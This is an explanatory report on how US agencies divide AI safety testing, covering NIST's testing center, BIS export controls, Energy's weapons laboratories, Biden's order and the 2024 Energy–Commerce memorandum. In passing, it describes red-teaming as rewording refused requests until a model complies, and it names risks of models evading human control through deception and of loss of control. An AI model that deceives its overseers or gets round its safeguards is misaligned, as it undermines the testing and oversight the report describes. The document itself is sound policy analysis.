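# How US federal AI safety work is divided among the Department of Energy, the Department of Commerce and NIST

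## The agencies, their legal powers and how they make agreements

Several US government agencies test advanced AI models for danger. They mainly check whether a model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Some of these agencies also write standards for this testing, and a few can act on the results. Since 2023, presidents, cabinet secretaries and agency heads have divided this work through orders and agreements that differ widely in legal force, and they have changed the arrangement several times. Congress has never passed a law dividing the work among the agencies.

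The Department of Commerce and the Department of Energy have done most of the federal government's AI safety work. Commerce includes the civilian testing unit and the government's main standards agency, and Energy includes the nuclear weapons laboratories. During 2026, the White House and the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, each took over part of the work.

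### Commerce: a testing unit without powers and a bureau with them

The Department of Commerce is a loose collection of bureaus that also runs the census, the patent office and the weather service. Two of its parts matter for AI safety, and they have nearly opposite powers.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Congress founded in 1901, develops reliable ways to measure things so that companies and other agencies can use the same standards. The legal basis for its AI work is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. According to the legislative notes on CounselStack, a legal reference site, the act added a new section to the federal code alongside its definition of AI. Under that section, NIST develops standards and a risk-management framework that companies can choose to use. The section does not let NIST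 fine a company, inspect its offices or demand a copy of its model. Some NIST cybersecurity standards bind federal agencies, but only because a separate statute requires those agencies to follow them.

Inside NIST sits the unit that tests AI models, hereafter "the Center". It has had three names.

| Name | In use | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute (AISI) | 2023 to June 2025 | Commerce sets up the unit inside NIST |
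| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announces a reform on 3 June 2025 |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Since autumn 2026 | President Trump orders agencies to write "super intelligence" for AI on 29 September 2026 |

The last date is approximate. NIST revised its general AI page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, the day after Trump signed the order. The Center's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is undated. The tasks it lists match those in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) almost line for line, with "SI" in place of "AI". The Center is industry's main government contact for testing. It makes voluntary agreements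 with developers, leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, and examines foreign models for backdoors.

A week before the Center was renamed in 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick described to an awards-ceremony audience a place where someone could check whether a model was safe, and added "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). No statute created the Center, so a secretary could rename it with a press statement, and a later secretary could close it about as easily.

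Commerce also contains the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and can compel companies to comply. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it decides which goods, software and technical know-how need a licence before they leave the country, and it can refuse the licence. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. Wilful violations are crimes, and Congress exempted most decisions under the act from the public-comment procedures and court review that slow other regulators down. In AI, the best-known use of this power is over chips. Commerce approved sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors. In June 2026 it applied export controls to AI models themselves. Lutnick had named BIS in 2025 as one of the bureaus the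 Center would coordinate with. Companies deal with the Center's testing unit by choice, but it answers to the same secretary as BIS, which can block their foreign sales.

### Energy: the weapons laboratories

The Department of Energy descends from the Manhattan Project, and nuclear weapons still take a large share of its budget. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent agency inside the department, maintains US nuclear warheads and works to keep nuclear weapons and materials away from other countries and terrorists. Much of the department's research happens at its 17 national laboratories. Contractors, including universities and engineering firms, run all but one. Three of the laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design nuclear weapons and keep them in working order. Most of the others do civilian science.

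This inheritance gives Energy several resources that could help it test AI. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) lists AI testbeds (controlled environments for trying out AI systems) at seven facilities and, as of September 2025, the three fastest supercomputers in the world. One testbed, at Livermore, is used to probe models for weaknesses that would matter if a power company used them to run the grid. The department was also developing its own AI models for nuclear nonproliferation work, and it called them critical for assessing the nuclear risks of "external proprietary models", meaning the ones that private companies build. It also has thousands of people with security clearances who know how a nuclear weapon works.

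NIST has nothing comparable. But Energy, like NIST, cannot order an AI company to hand over a model. Energy has also been less involved in setting standards for the software industry, and its weapons specialists cannot publish much of what they find, whereas outsiders need to be able to check the method behind a NIST standard before they adopt it. If Energy did all the testing, the tests might be better informed, but outsiders would learn less from them.

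The two departments' descriptions of their own work overlap more than this contrast suggests. NIST lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the Center's focus. The U.S. Department of Energy's topic page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists adversarial testing against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and against cyber threats to the power grid, as part of the department's work. Both lists therefore include biology, chemistry and part of cybersecurity, while only Energy's includes nuclear weapons.

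### What a test involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. The simplest kind uses fixed questions and an answer key. Another kind, which takes more work, measures "uplift", or how much a model changes what a person can accomplish, typically by giving the same task to people with and without the model. NIST is taking public comments on a draft guide to uplift studies until 22 February 2027.

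In red-teaming, people try to make a model behave dangerously, for instance by rewording a request it has refused until it complies. President Biden's order on AI, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined the practice as a structured search for flaws, often in a controlled setting and together with the developer. Exam-style tests give scores that testers can compare across models, whereas a red team can show that a safeguard fails but never that it holds against everyone.

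Pre-deployment testing takes place before a model is released, while its developer can still fix it or hold it back. Evaluators need the developer's cooperation to get access at that stage, but they need much less of it after release. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its files. The Center could therefore assess it without asking Z.ai, but by then copies that others had downloaded could not be recalled.

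The same test procedure can be classified or unclassified, depending on the source of the questions. If testers draw questions about chemical weapons from textbooks, the test is unclassified, and they can send the questions to the company's servers over an ordinary connection and publish the score. If they draw the questions from intelligence files about how a particular group tried to make nerve gas, the test is classified. They then need colleagues with clearances and an isolated computer in a guarded room, and the company may have to deliver a copy of its model to that room. The company may be told that the model did alarmingly well, but not on which questions.

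### Restricted Data

The secrecy rules for nuclear weapons are stricter and have a different legal source. Most government secrets exist because an official decided to classify them under a president's executive order. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 instead defines as Restricted Data all data on three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. Information on these subjects is restricted without an official's decision and stays so until the government removes it from the category. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and in the government's view it makes no difference who thought of it or where.

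The government tested that view in 1979, when it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had pieced the account together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication. The government dropped the case some months later, after similar material had appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows the law to apply that broadly. An AI model trained on the public literature raises a similar question if it can combine that material on request.

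This complicates testing a model. A probing question about warhead design reveals what designers worry about, so the question list may be Restricted Data, and the answer key almost certainly is. If the model answers correctly, the transcript also becomes Restricted Data, and the computer that holds it needs matching protection. Telling a company that a certain answer was right confirms a secret, and a long-standing rule bars cleared staff from commenting on the accuracy of weapons information that appears in public. Anyone who handles this information must have the right clearance and a need to know, and someone who passes it on with intent to harm the United States can face life in prison.

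Agencies outside Energy can still legally test AI models for nuclear knowledge. The Defense Department handles Restricted Data every day, and a Commerce employee can hold the necessary clearance. The Center could also write unclassified questions on neighbouring subjects, such as general reactor physics, and use the results as a rough proxy. But those results would not show whether a model knows the restricted information itself. To test for that, the Center would have to duplicate people, rooms and computers that Energy already has. Chemistry and biology have no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. Much of the dangerous knowledge in those fields is published in ordinary journals, which is one reason a civilian unit can do serious work on it.

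### Five instruments, from statutes to handshakes

A statute binds everyone, including the president, private companies and the agencies. Only Congress can repeal or amend one, either with the president's signature or by overriding a veto with a two-thirds vote in both chambers, though a court can strike it down. The Atomic Energy Act and the Export Control Reform Act are statutes, and the legal definition of AI is also set by statute.

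A president cannot change that statutory definition by order. Trump's renaming order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), changed the term that agencies use for AI but left the definition in place. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that "super intelligence" in the order means whatever the statute already defines as AI, and that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, got 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress to consider. Existing rules, contracts and grants kept the old term.

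An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Each order has a number, appears in the Federal Register (the government's daily gazette) and cites the authority behind it, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. That authority must come from the Constitution or a statute, and an order can impose a duty on a private company only where the law already lets the president do so. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which is Executive Order 14409, opens by citing the Constitution and the laws in general terms. In it, Trump asked but did not require AI developers to let the government examine new models before release. A president also cannot appropriate money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis for members of Congress, pointed out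 that the order relies on existing funds and leaves unclear who will pay for some of the new tasks.

Company executives cannot add obligations for themselves to an order by signing it alongside the president. Stanciuc described six technology leaders' signatures as part of the September document, but Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that the companies had signed a separate accord. The difference matters somewhat legally because a company accord of that kind, unlike the order, does not bind agencies.

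Any president can revoke an executive order with a signature, but revocation does not by itself undo what agencies have set up while it was in force. Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the first broad order on AI safety, on 30 October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later Trump signed another order requiring officials to review the actions taken under Biden's order and suspend or rescind those that conflicted with the new policy. The Center, which had not yet been renamed, continued to operate after the order that had shaped its early work was rescinded.

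National security memoranda usually come next in such a list, though more by custom than by law. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2000 that a presidential directive has the same legal effect as an executive order, whatever its title, and that it stays in force after a change of president. A memorandum binds the same agencies, and a president can revoke it just as easily. The practical difference is that a memorandum need not appear in the Federal Register and parts of it can be secret. In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, of 5 June 2026, Trump directed officials including the secretaries of defense and energy and the NSA director to help industry secure data centers and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

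A memorandum of understanding (MOU) records how two agencies intend to cooperate. Agency heads or their deputies sign it, either side can usually withdraw after giving notice, and most MOUs state that they create no enforceable rights. An MOU cannot give an agency a power that Congress has not granted, and it does not bind companies. It usually does not transfer money either; for one agency to pay another, they need a further agreement under a statute such as the Economy Act. The Center has an MOU with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing arm, under which it supports the evaluation of AI tools that agencies might buy. Energy and Commerce signed their MOU on AI safety in August 2024. If one agency does not do what it agreed to, the other cannot sue, but it can complain to the White House. That may be enough if the president, who oversees both, cares about the outcome.

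The weakest instrument is the voluntary agreement with a company. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed one giving NIST access to major new models before and after release. Either party can withdraw from such an agreement, and a company that never signed one has no obligations under it. The Congressional Research Service noted that these agreements did not cover some frontier developers or provide for public transparency about the testing. A cooperative research and development agreement, such as the Center has with the non-profit OpenMined, is more binding. Federal law authorises government laboratories, including the Department of Energy's, to sign these as contracts with terms on inventions and confidential information, but outside parties still choose whether to sign.

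Companies have had reasons to cooperate voluntarily. They get expert testers, some warning of the government's concerns and, in weapons-related fields, a check they cannot lawfully run themselves. They also know that the Commerce Department, which asks for their cooperation, includes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency.

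## October 2023 to August 2024: the first division of AI testing

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave more than 20 agencies instructions with deadlines of 30 to 365 days, according to slides in the Department of Energy's *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024). Much of the order concerns matters other than dangerous models, such as visas, patents and workplace monitoring. Section 4 contains most of the work on dangerous models and divides it mainly between Commerce and Energy. It also assigns the Department of Homeland Security a study of AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

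| Task | Lead | Agencies to coordinate with or consult | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety guidelines, red-teaming procedures and benchmarks | Commerce, through NIST | Energy, Homeland Security | 270 days (26 July 2024) |
| Evaluation tools and testbeds for six kinds of threat | Energy | Other agencies responsible for critical-infrastructure sectors | 270 days (26 July 2024) |
| Company reports on large training runs and computing clusters | Commerce | State, Defense, Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, on the thresholds | 90 days (28 January 2024) |
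| Study of AI and CBRN threats | Homeland Security | Energy, White House science office | 180 days (27 April 2024) |
| Office to coordinate AI work across Energy | Energy | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, several White House offices | 180 days (27 April 2024) |

### What each department had to do

Biden asked NIST to write guidelines on building AI systems safely, including supplements on generative AI to two frameworks it had already published. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) for capabilities that could cause harm, beginning with cybersecurity and biosecurity. Its red-teaming guidelines were for AI companies to use in testing their own models and did not cover AI in national security systems.

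The Department of Energy had 270 days to plan how it would build tools for testing AI models, and it had to carry out the plan as far as the law and its available funds allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model could produce output that posed a nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threat. They also had to work on models somewhat more capable than those that existed in 2023. Biden asked the department to develop guardrails against the same threats, and he allowed it to do all of this work only to protect against those threats.

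The reporting requirement, by contrast, bound private companies. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information from companies to judge whether US industry can support the national defense. Commerce had to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Biden defined this as a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. His examples were helping non-experts obtain CBRN weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

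That definition is hard to apply to a model that nobody has trained yet. Biden therefore set a provisional threshold that companies could calculate in advance. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them if the machines sat in a single data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. A cluster of that capacity running at full speed would take about 11.6 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

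Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (its learned parameters), how they protected those weights from theft, and the results of their red-team tests. Until NIST published its guidelines, the results had to include any tests concerning biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. This interim list did not include nuclear or chemical weapons, although both appeared in Biden's definition of the models.

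Homeland Security's study was broader. The department had to consult experts from the Department of Energy, AI companies and elsewhere, then tell the president which types of AI model might present chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks and how the government should regulate or oversee those models.

### Where the assignments overlapped

Biden told Commerce to coordinate with Energy on the guidelines and on making testbeds available, but gave Energy no matching duty. Energy had to consult companies, academics and outside evaluators, and to work with other agencies responsible for infrastructure sectors, such as the Treasury for banking, where the energy secretary thought it appropriate. Commerce was not one of those agencies, so Energy could have completed its plan without consulting NIST.

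The overlap was an obvious problem in biology. NIST was to develop benchmarks for biosecurity and Energy was to develop tools to evaluate biological threats, both by the same date, while Homeland Security was to study the same danger. Benchmarks and evaluation tools can be defined separately, but in practice both usually consist of a set of tasks and a way of scoring the answers, and both need biologists to write them. The departments' work also overlapped in cybersecurity, because an attack on a power grid often goes through a computer network. Overlap was less of a problem for nuclear weapons, since NIST had no specific assignment there.

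Biden also did not specify who would see the companies' reports. Energy had a say in setting the thresholds, but section 4 did not instruct Commerce to share the red-team results. It also did not require any agency to test each new model before release, although Biden's opening principles called for testing AI systems before they were used.

The Department of Energy's own account of the assignments overstated its role in evaluating CBRN misuse. Its *Innovation, Safety, and Security* (2023), posted the day after the order was signed, said that Energy and the White House science office would lead the evaluation "in consultation with" Homeland Security. The order actually put Homeland Security in charge, in consultation with the other two. The mistake probably had little effect.

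Energy and Commerce later set out how they would work together in a memorandum of understanding, which they signed in August 2024.

### An institute without a statute

Energy subtitled its post "DOE Leads on AI". A day later, on 1 November 2023, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced the creation of the Center, then named the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), to "lead the U.S. government's efforts on AI safety and trust". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was in Britain at the time for an international summit on AI safety.

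Section 4 of the order gave the work to the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director. It did not mention an institute, and Raimondo's department chose to create a unit for the work. The announcement cited President Biden's direction but no statute. The unit's duties included evaluating the most advanced models, developing standards for testing them and for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing places for researchers to run tests. The day after the announcement, NIST began recruiting outside organisations for a supporting consortium (NIST, 2023). Raimondo later appointed Elizabeth Kelly as the first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

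This route was fast because Commerce did not have to wait for Congress, but it left the Center without a permanent legal basis. In July 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (2024) and two other organisations gave the Senate Commerce Committee a letter from 50 groups asking Congress to authorise the Center. Congress had still not done so after Trump returned to office, when Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* described the Center as temporary and urged lawmakers to make it permanent.

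On 29 August 2024 the Center announced its voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed as separate memoranda of understanding. The agreements provided for access to new models and for joint research on evaluating capabilities and risks and reducing those risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Center planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

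These agreements let the Center choose and run its own tests on companies' models, whereas the compulsory reports gave Commerce the results of tests that companies had run themselves. By 30 October 2024, the Center had begun testing major models before release, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). But NIST did not announce any right to delay a release if a test went badly.

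The Center had also started the written work that Biden had assigned to NIST. On 26 July 2024, 270 days after the order, NIST published the Center's first draft guidance, meant to help developers evaluate and reduce the risks of generative AI and dual-use foundation models.

### What Energy built

The Department of Energy opened its coordinating office on 12 December 2023, more than four months early. The department's *DOE Launches New Office to Coordinate Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023) named Helena Fu, a former National Security Council official, as the office's director. Fu also became the department's chief AI officer. The office covered AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and semiconductors, and was to be the department's single point of contact on all of them.

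Fu reported to the under secretary for science and innovation. A separate under secretary heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons laboratories. The new office therefore had to coordinate weapons specialists it did not manage.

The day after the office opened, Helena Fu told a House committee that NNSA laboratories were already assessing how AI could improve an adversary's understanding of nuclear devices (*Testimony of Helena Fu*, 2023). NNSA was also analysing model outputs with companies to help them develop protections. Fu argued that industry could not handle such risks alone because intelligence and national security agencies held much of the relevant threat information. Energy was helping Commerce with its cybersecurity and biosecurity benchmarks and running its own red-team tests.

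The Department of Energy could test AI on machines it had bought largely for other purposes. *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes systems ranging from single processors to hundreds of linked computers. Some handle open research and others classified data. Other agencies could use the testbeds too. The department also planned to work with the Center on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let researchers analyse data without exposing confidential details.

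By September 2024, Energy's slides listed model evaluation for "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, and cyber threats". Biden's order had not used the word "cyber" in Energy's list of threats, though it had included the closely related areas of critical infrastructure and energy security. The order had also made cybersecurity a focus of NIST's benchmarks, so the two agencies' assignments already overlapped, and now their work did too. A month later, the White House reported that Energy had already used its tools to test the risk that models posed to nuclear security, but it did not name the models or give the results.

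### The reporting rule and the end of the order

Commerce gave the reporting work to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), its export-control agency, which already surveyed defense suppliers under the Defense Production Act. BIS sent a mandatory survey to AI companies on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. According to the White House, companies responded with red-team results, training plans and details of their computing clusters.

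Biden wanted continuing reports, which a single survey could not provide, so BIS proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. Every quarter, a company would email BIS if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. After that, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological data.

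BIS also changed the definition of a large cluster. It raised the networking threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some slower systems. It dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data center, which would prevent a company from avoiding the rule by spreading a fast cluster over several sites.

The Defense Production Act shaped how BIS justified its questions. BIS argued that arms makers would need advanced models, that those models had to be reliable and secure, and that the defense industry had to prepare for enemies using AI to develop weapons. On that reasoning, a company's tests for bioweapons risk mattered because they could show where the defense industry needed investment. The government would also learn from the same answers whether a commercial product was dangerous, which was closer to Biden's purpose in section 4.

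The reporting burden would have been small. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It also said the 10²⁶ threshold exceeded the computing used to train "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule was mainly a way for the government to learn about the next generation of models before companies released them.

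The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, but there was still no final rule when Biden left office on 20 January 2025. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 that day in item (ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The follow-up order in the Federal Register (2025) assigned the review of agencies' earlier work to the president's science adviser, national security adviser, and special adviser for AI and crypto.

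The revocation came too late to stop most of the one-off tasks. The Biden White House had said in October 2024 that agencies had completed every action due in the first year, more than a hundred in all. Continuing duties were more vulnerable, and the most important of these for AI testing was the reporting requirement. The Defense Production Act still allowed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to survey companies, but BIS no longer had a presidential instruction to collect regular reports on AI models. An online regulation tracker lists BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposal and shows no final rule.

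The Department of Energy's coordinating office outlasted the order that required it. In September 2025, it and two other offices prepared the department's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025), which covers the department's own use of AI.

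## August 2024: the Energy–Commerce memorandum, clause by clause

Biden's order gave the Departments of Energy and Commerce overlapping assignments in AI testing but no procedure for resolving the overlap. In the summer of 2024, officials from both departments signed a six-page agreement, the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding*. It divides the tests between the departments by type of threat and by secrecy, in more detail than the order did. Commerce acted through NIST and NIST's testing unit, the US AI Safety Institute (AISI, hereafter "the Center").

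### Signatures, dates and legal authority

Geraldine Richmond, Energy's under secretary for science and innovation, signed first, on 22 July 2024. Jill Hruby signed for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the weapons agency she headed within Energy. The date was apparently 16 August, which appears in the published document's file name. Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, signed on 22 August as Commerce's only representative. Export controls, which a different Commerce bureau runs, appear only in a reminder that both departments must obey them.

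The memorandum took effect with the last signature and lasts five years, so it expires on 22 August 2029 unless the departments renew it in writing. *Energy and Commerce Departments Sign Pact to Evaluate AI Safety*, a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives the same year. The departments can end the agreement together at any time, and either can leave on its own with at least 30 days' notice.

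Each department cited statutes as its authority to sign. Energy relied on section 646 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code. That section lets the energy secretary make contracts, cooperative agreements and similar arrangements with public agencies, but only with money Congress has already appropriated. Commerce cited NIST's general functions in Title 15, which include cooperating with other agencies on standard practices. It also cited the Code's section on NIST's AI work, in which Congress had already named Energy as a partner in writing NIST's voluntary risk-management framework and allowed NIST to set up testbeds in coordination with other agencies.

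None of these provisions divides weapons tests between the departments. Biden's order appears only in the memorandum's background section, as the source of some shared tasks on testbeds and privacy. The departments did not cite it as legal authority, which became important once Trump revoked the order.

The departments intended to announce the agreement in joint press releases within 30 days, by 21 September. They announced it on 30 October, the first anniversary of Biden's order and 69 days after Locascio signed. In the meantime, Helena Fu, whom the memorandum names as Energy's coordinator, testified to the Senate energy committee on 12 September. She told the senators about Energy's red-teaming and its support for the Center but did not mention the memorandum.

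The two press releases are nearly identical, except that each department describes itself as helping the other. In the Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), Energy and its laboratories lend their expertise to the Center and NIST, while in the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department and DOE Sign Memorandum of Understanding*, the Center and NIST lend theirs to Energy. Both releases highlight classified tests for chemical and biological risks, but neither mentions nuclear weapons, the subject on which the departments had agreed most clearly.

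### Who tests for which threat

| Threat | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Energy leads | Energy leads |
| Radiological | Energy leads | Energy leads |
| Chemical | Commerce leads; Energy also performs them | Energy performs them |
| Biological | Commerce leads; Energy also performs them | Energy performs them |
| Cyber | Commerce leads | No one named |
| Autonomy | Commerce leads | No one named |
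| Loss of control | Commerce leads | No one named |
| Other effects on national security, public safety, the economy and society | Commerce leads | No one named |

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The departments did not define "autonomy" or "loss of control". In AI testing, autonomy usually means a model's ability to carry out long tasks without human help, and loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop a system.

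The departments also did not define "lead". It could mean choosing the tests, coordinating everyone who runs them, or doing most of the testing. The ambiguity hardly matters for nuclear and radiological threats, because Energy is responsible for both classified and unclassified tests. It matters more for chemical and biological threats, where Energy can run unclassified tests that Commerce is supposed to lead.

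Unclassified nuclear tests probably fall to Energy, because the departments gave it that subject by name. Commerce's list of threats is open-ended and, read literally, could also cover these tests, since they concern national security. But it would be odd to let the general wording override the specific assignment.

The memorandum omits threats to critical infrastructure and energy security, both of which Biden's order, as printed in the Federal Register, had assigned to Energy. Both press releases nevertheless list them among the risks that the departments would evaluate. An unclassified test of whether a model could help someone shut down a power grid would most naturally fall under "cyber", which Commerce leads, although Energy knows far more about the grid.

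Commerce also leads negotiations with AI companies for access to their models, on behalf of both departments. NIST announced the Center's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI one week after Locascio signed the memorandum. Commerce also intended to connect Energy with foreign governments and outside evaluators. But the memorandum leaves each department free to work with any company or agency, so an NNSA laboratory that already had contacts at a company could keep using them.

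The memorandum also covers open models, which either department can test without negotiating.

### Computers, secrets and laboratory staff

Energy intended to tell Commerce which of its testbeds, including supercomputers, were suitable for AI work. Cleared Commerce staff with a need to know could also learn about classified cloud systems. If Commerce asked to use any of these systems, Energy would make its "best effort within existing processes" to accommodate the request, but Commerce had no reserved time.

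The clause on classified results is also narrow. Energy intended to "read in" Commerce staff (give named people access to a particular secret) where necessary and appropriate, provided they had the right clearance. Those people would learn a test's outcomes and conclusions, but not necessarily its questions or method. Both departments also planned to share red-teaming techniques and results "as appropriate". That could include methods, but whoever holds the information decides whether to share it.

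This arrangement is awkward for NIST, a measurement agency whose scientists normally want to know how someone got a number before they rely on it. But Energy could hardly have promised to hand over its nuclear question lists, which can themselves be secret.

Energy also agreed to work with Commerce on "profiles" of NIST's AI risk-management framework. A profile adapts the general framework to one field. These profiles would cover fields that Energy's laboratories know well, such as scientific AI and the prevention of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Through the profiles, laboratory scientists who know from classified tests which safeguards fail could recommend better ones in public guidance without describing the tests. Someone would still have to check that the recommendations revealed nothing classified.

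Under the privacy clauses, which have little to do with weapons, Energy would develop privacy-enhancing tools for scientific use. Commerce would write guidelines on differential privacy, a method that adds measured random noise to results so that they reveal very little about any one person in the data.

The memorandum gives companies' trade secrets limited protection. Staff should mark sensitive information before sharing it, but the memorandum is not a confidentiality agreement. If the departments need one, the two coordinators and the departments' lawyers have to negotiate it. By contrast, when companies give NIST information to help it develop voluntary standards against cyber risks to critical infrastructure, the U.S. Code bars government agencies from using that information to regulate them. The memorandum has no such clause for AI tests, even though Commerce also contains an export-control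 bureau.

Energy's laboratory staff could take part only at the direction of Energy or the NNSA, and as the contractors' agreements for running the laboratories allowed. Commerce was therefore supposed to plan joint work through Energy's program offices, though scientists on both sides could talk to each other directly. A laboratory that wanted to join the Center's consortium of outside organisations needed a separate agreement.

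Fu and Elizabeth Kelly, the Center's director, were the two "principal coordinators". They intended to communicate regularly about red-teaming and national security and to meet as needed, which the departments expected to be at least once a year. Either coordinator could delegate tasks in writing, and either department could replace its coordinator by written notice.

### An example: testing a model before release

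Suppose that an invented company, Brackwater, plans to release a new model in six weeks and offers it to the government for testing.

The Center negotiates access for both departments. Brackwater agrees to let the Center's staff use the model over the internet but hesitates to give access to contractors at a weapons laboratory, some of whom also do research with Brackwater's competitors. The lawyers may need a week or two to write a confidentiality agreement. If Brackwater still refuses, Energy can approach the company directly, but neither department can use the memorandum to compel access.

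The Center starts on the unclassified tests for chemical, biological, cyber, autonomy and loss-of-control threats. Energy leads the nuclear and radiological tests. For the classified ones, a laboratory wants a copy of the model on an isolated computer. The Center leads the talks about access, so it would presumably have to request the copy, perhaps without knowing what the laboratory plans to ask the model. Asking a company to send its most valuable file to a third party is a much bigger request than asking for access over the internet. The memorandum has no terms for sending a copy and does not settle who pays for the computer.

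In the fourth week, the biology results conflict. The model does no better than a textbook on the Center's questions, but on Energy's classified test it solves a problem that had delayed a real weapons program. Different people may see different parts of these results.

| Result | Center staff | Energy staff | Brackwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center's unclassified tests | Yes | As appropriate | No clause; depends on its own agreement with the Center |
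| Energy's unclassified tests | As appropriate | Yes | No clause |
| Energy's classified tests | Outcomes and conclusions only, for cleared staff with a need to know | Only cleared staff with a need to know | No clause |

One cleared employee of the Center now knows that the Center's reassuring score is misleading, but cannot explain this to most colleagues or to Brackwater. The Center could delay its report or give the company a vague warning that its biology safeguards need work. The memorandum has no rule for choosing between these options, and no one is responsible for deciding which of the two results counts.

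In the cyber test, the model finds so many software flaws that the Center's staff want to try it against classified descriptions of military networks. The memorandum does not assign that further test to anyone. Energy has classified computers and could volunteer to run it, or the Center could ask the National Security Agency (NSA), which did not sign the memorandum.

Brackwater can release the model after six weeks. The departments set no deadline for finishing their tests, and the memorandum gives them no power to delay a release while they finish.

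### Weaknesses in the design

The chemical and biological overlap is easier to defend than it looks. It exists only in unclassified work, since only Energy is assigned the classified work. Two teams writing their own questions can catch each other's mistakes, which is useful while the science of testing is young. But someone has to compare the results, and the departments assigned no one to do it. Without that comparison, a company might go through two similar chemistry tests and receive two scores with no explanation of the difference.

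Commerce has kept a role alongside Energy in chemistry since then. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (October 2026) reported that Scale AI had published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the Center. DualChem is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry.

More seriously, the memorandum named no lead for classified cyber tests. Cyber capabilities were already among the main worries about AI in 2024, and a realistic test may well require classified information about networks and their weaknesses. The omission may be partly because neither department was the obvious choice, since the government's greatest cyber expertise was at the NSA. Biden gave the NSA this work two months later in a presidential memorandum.

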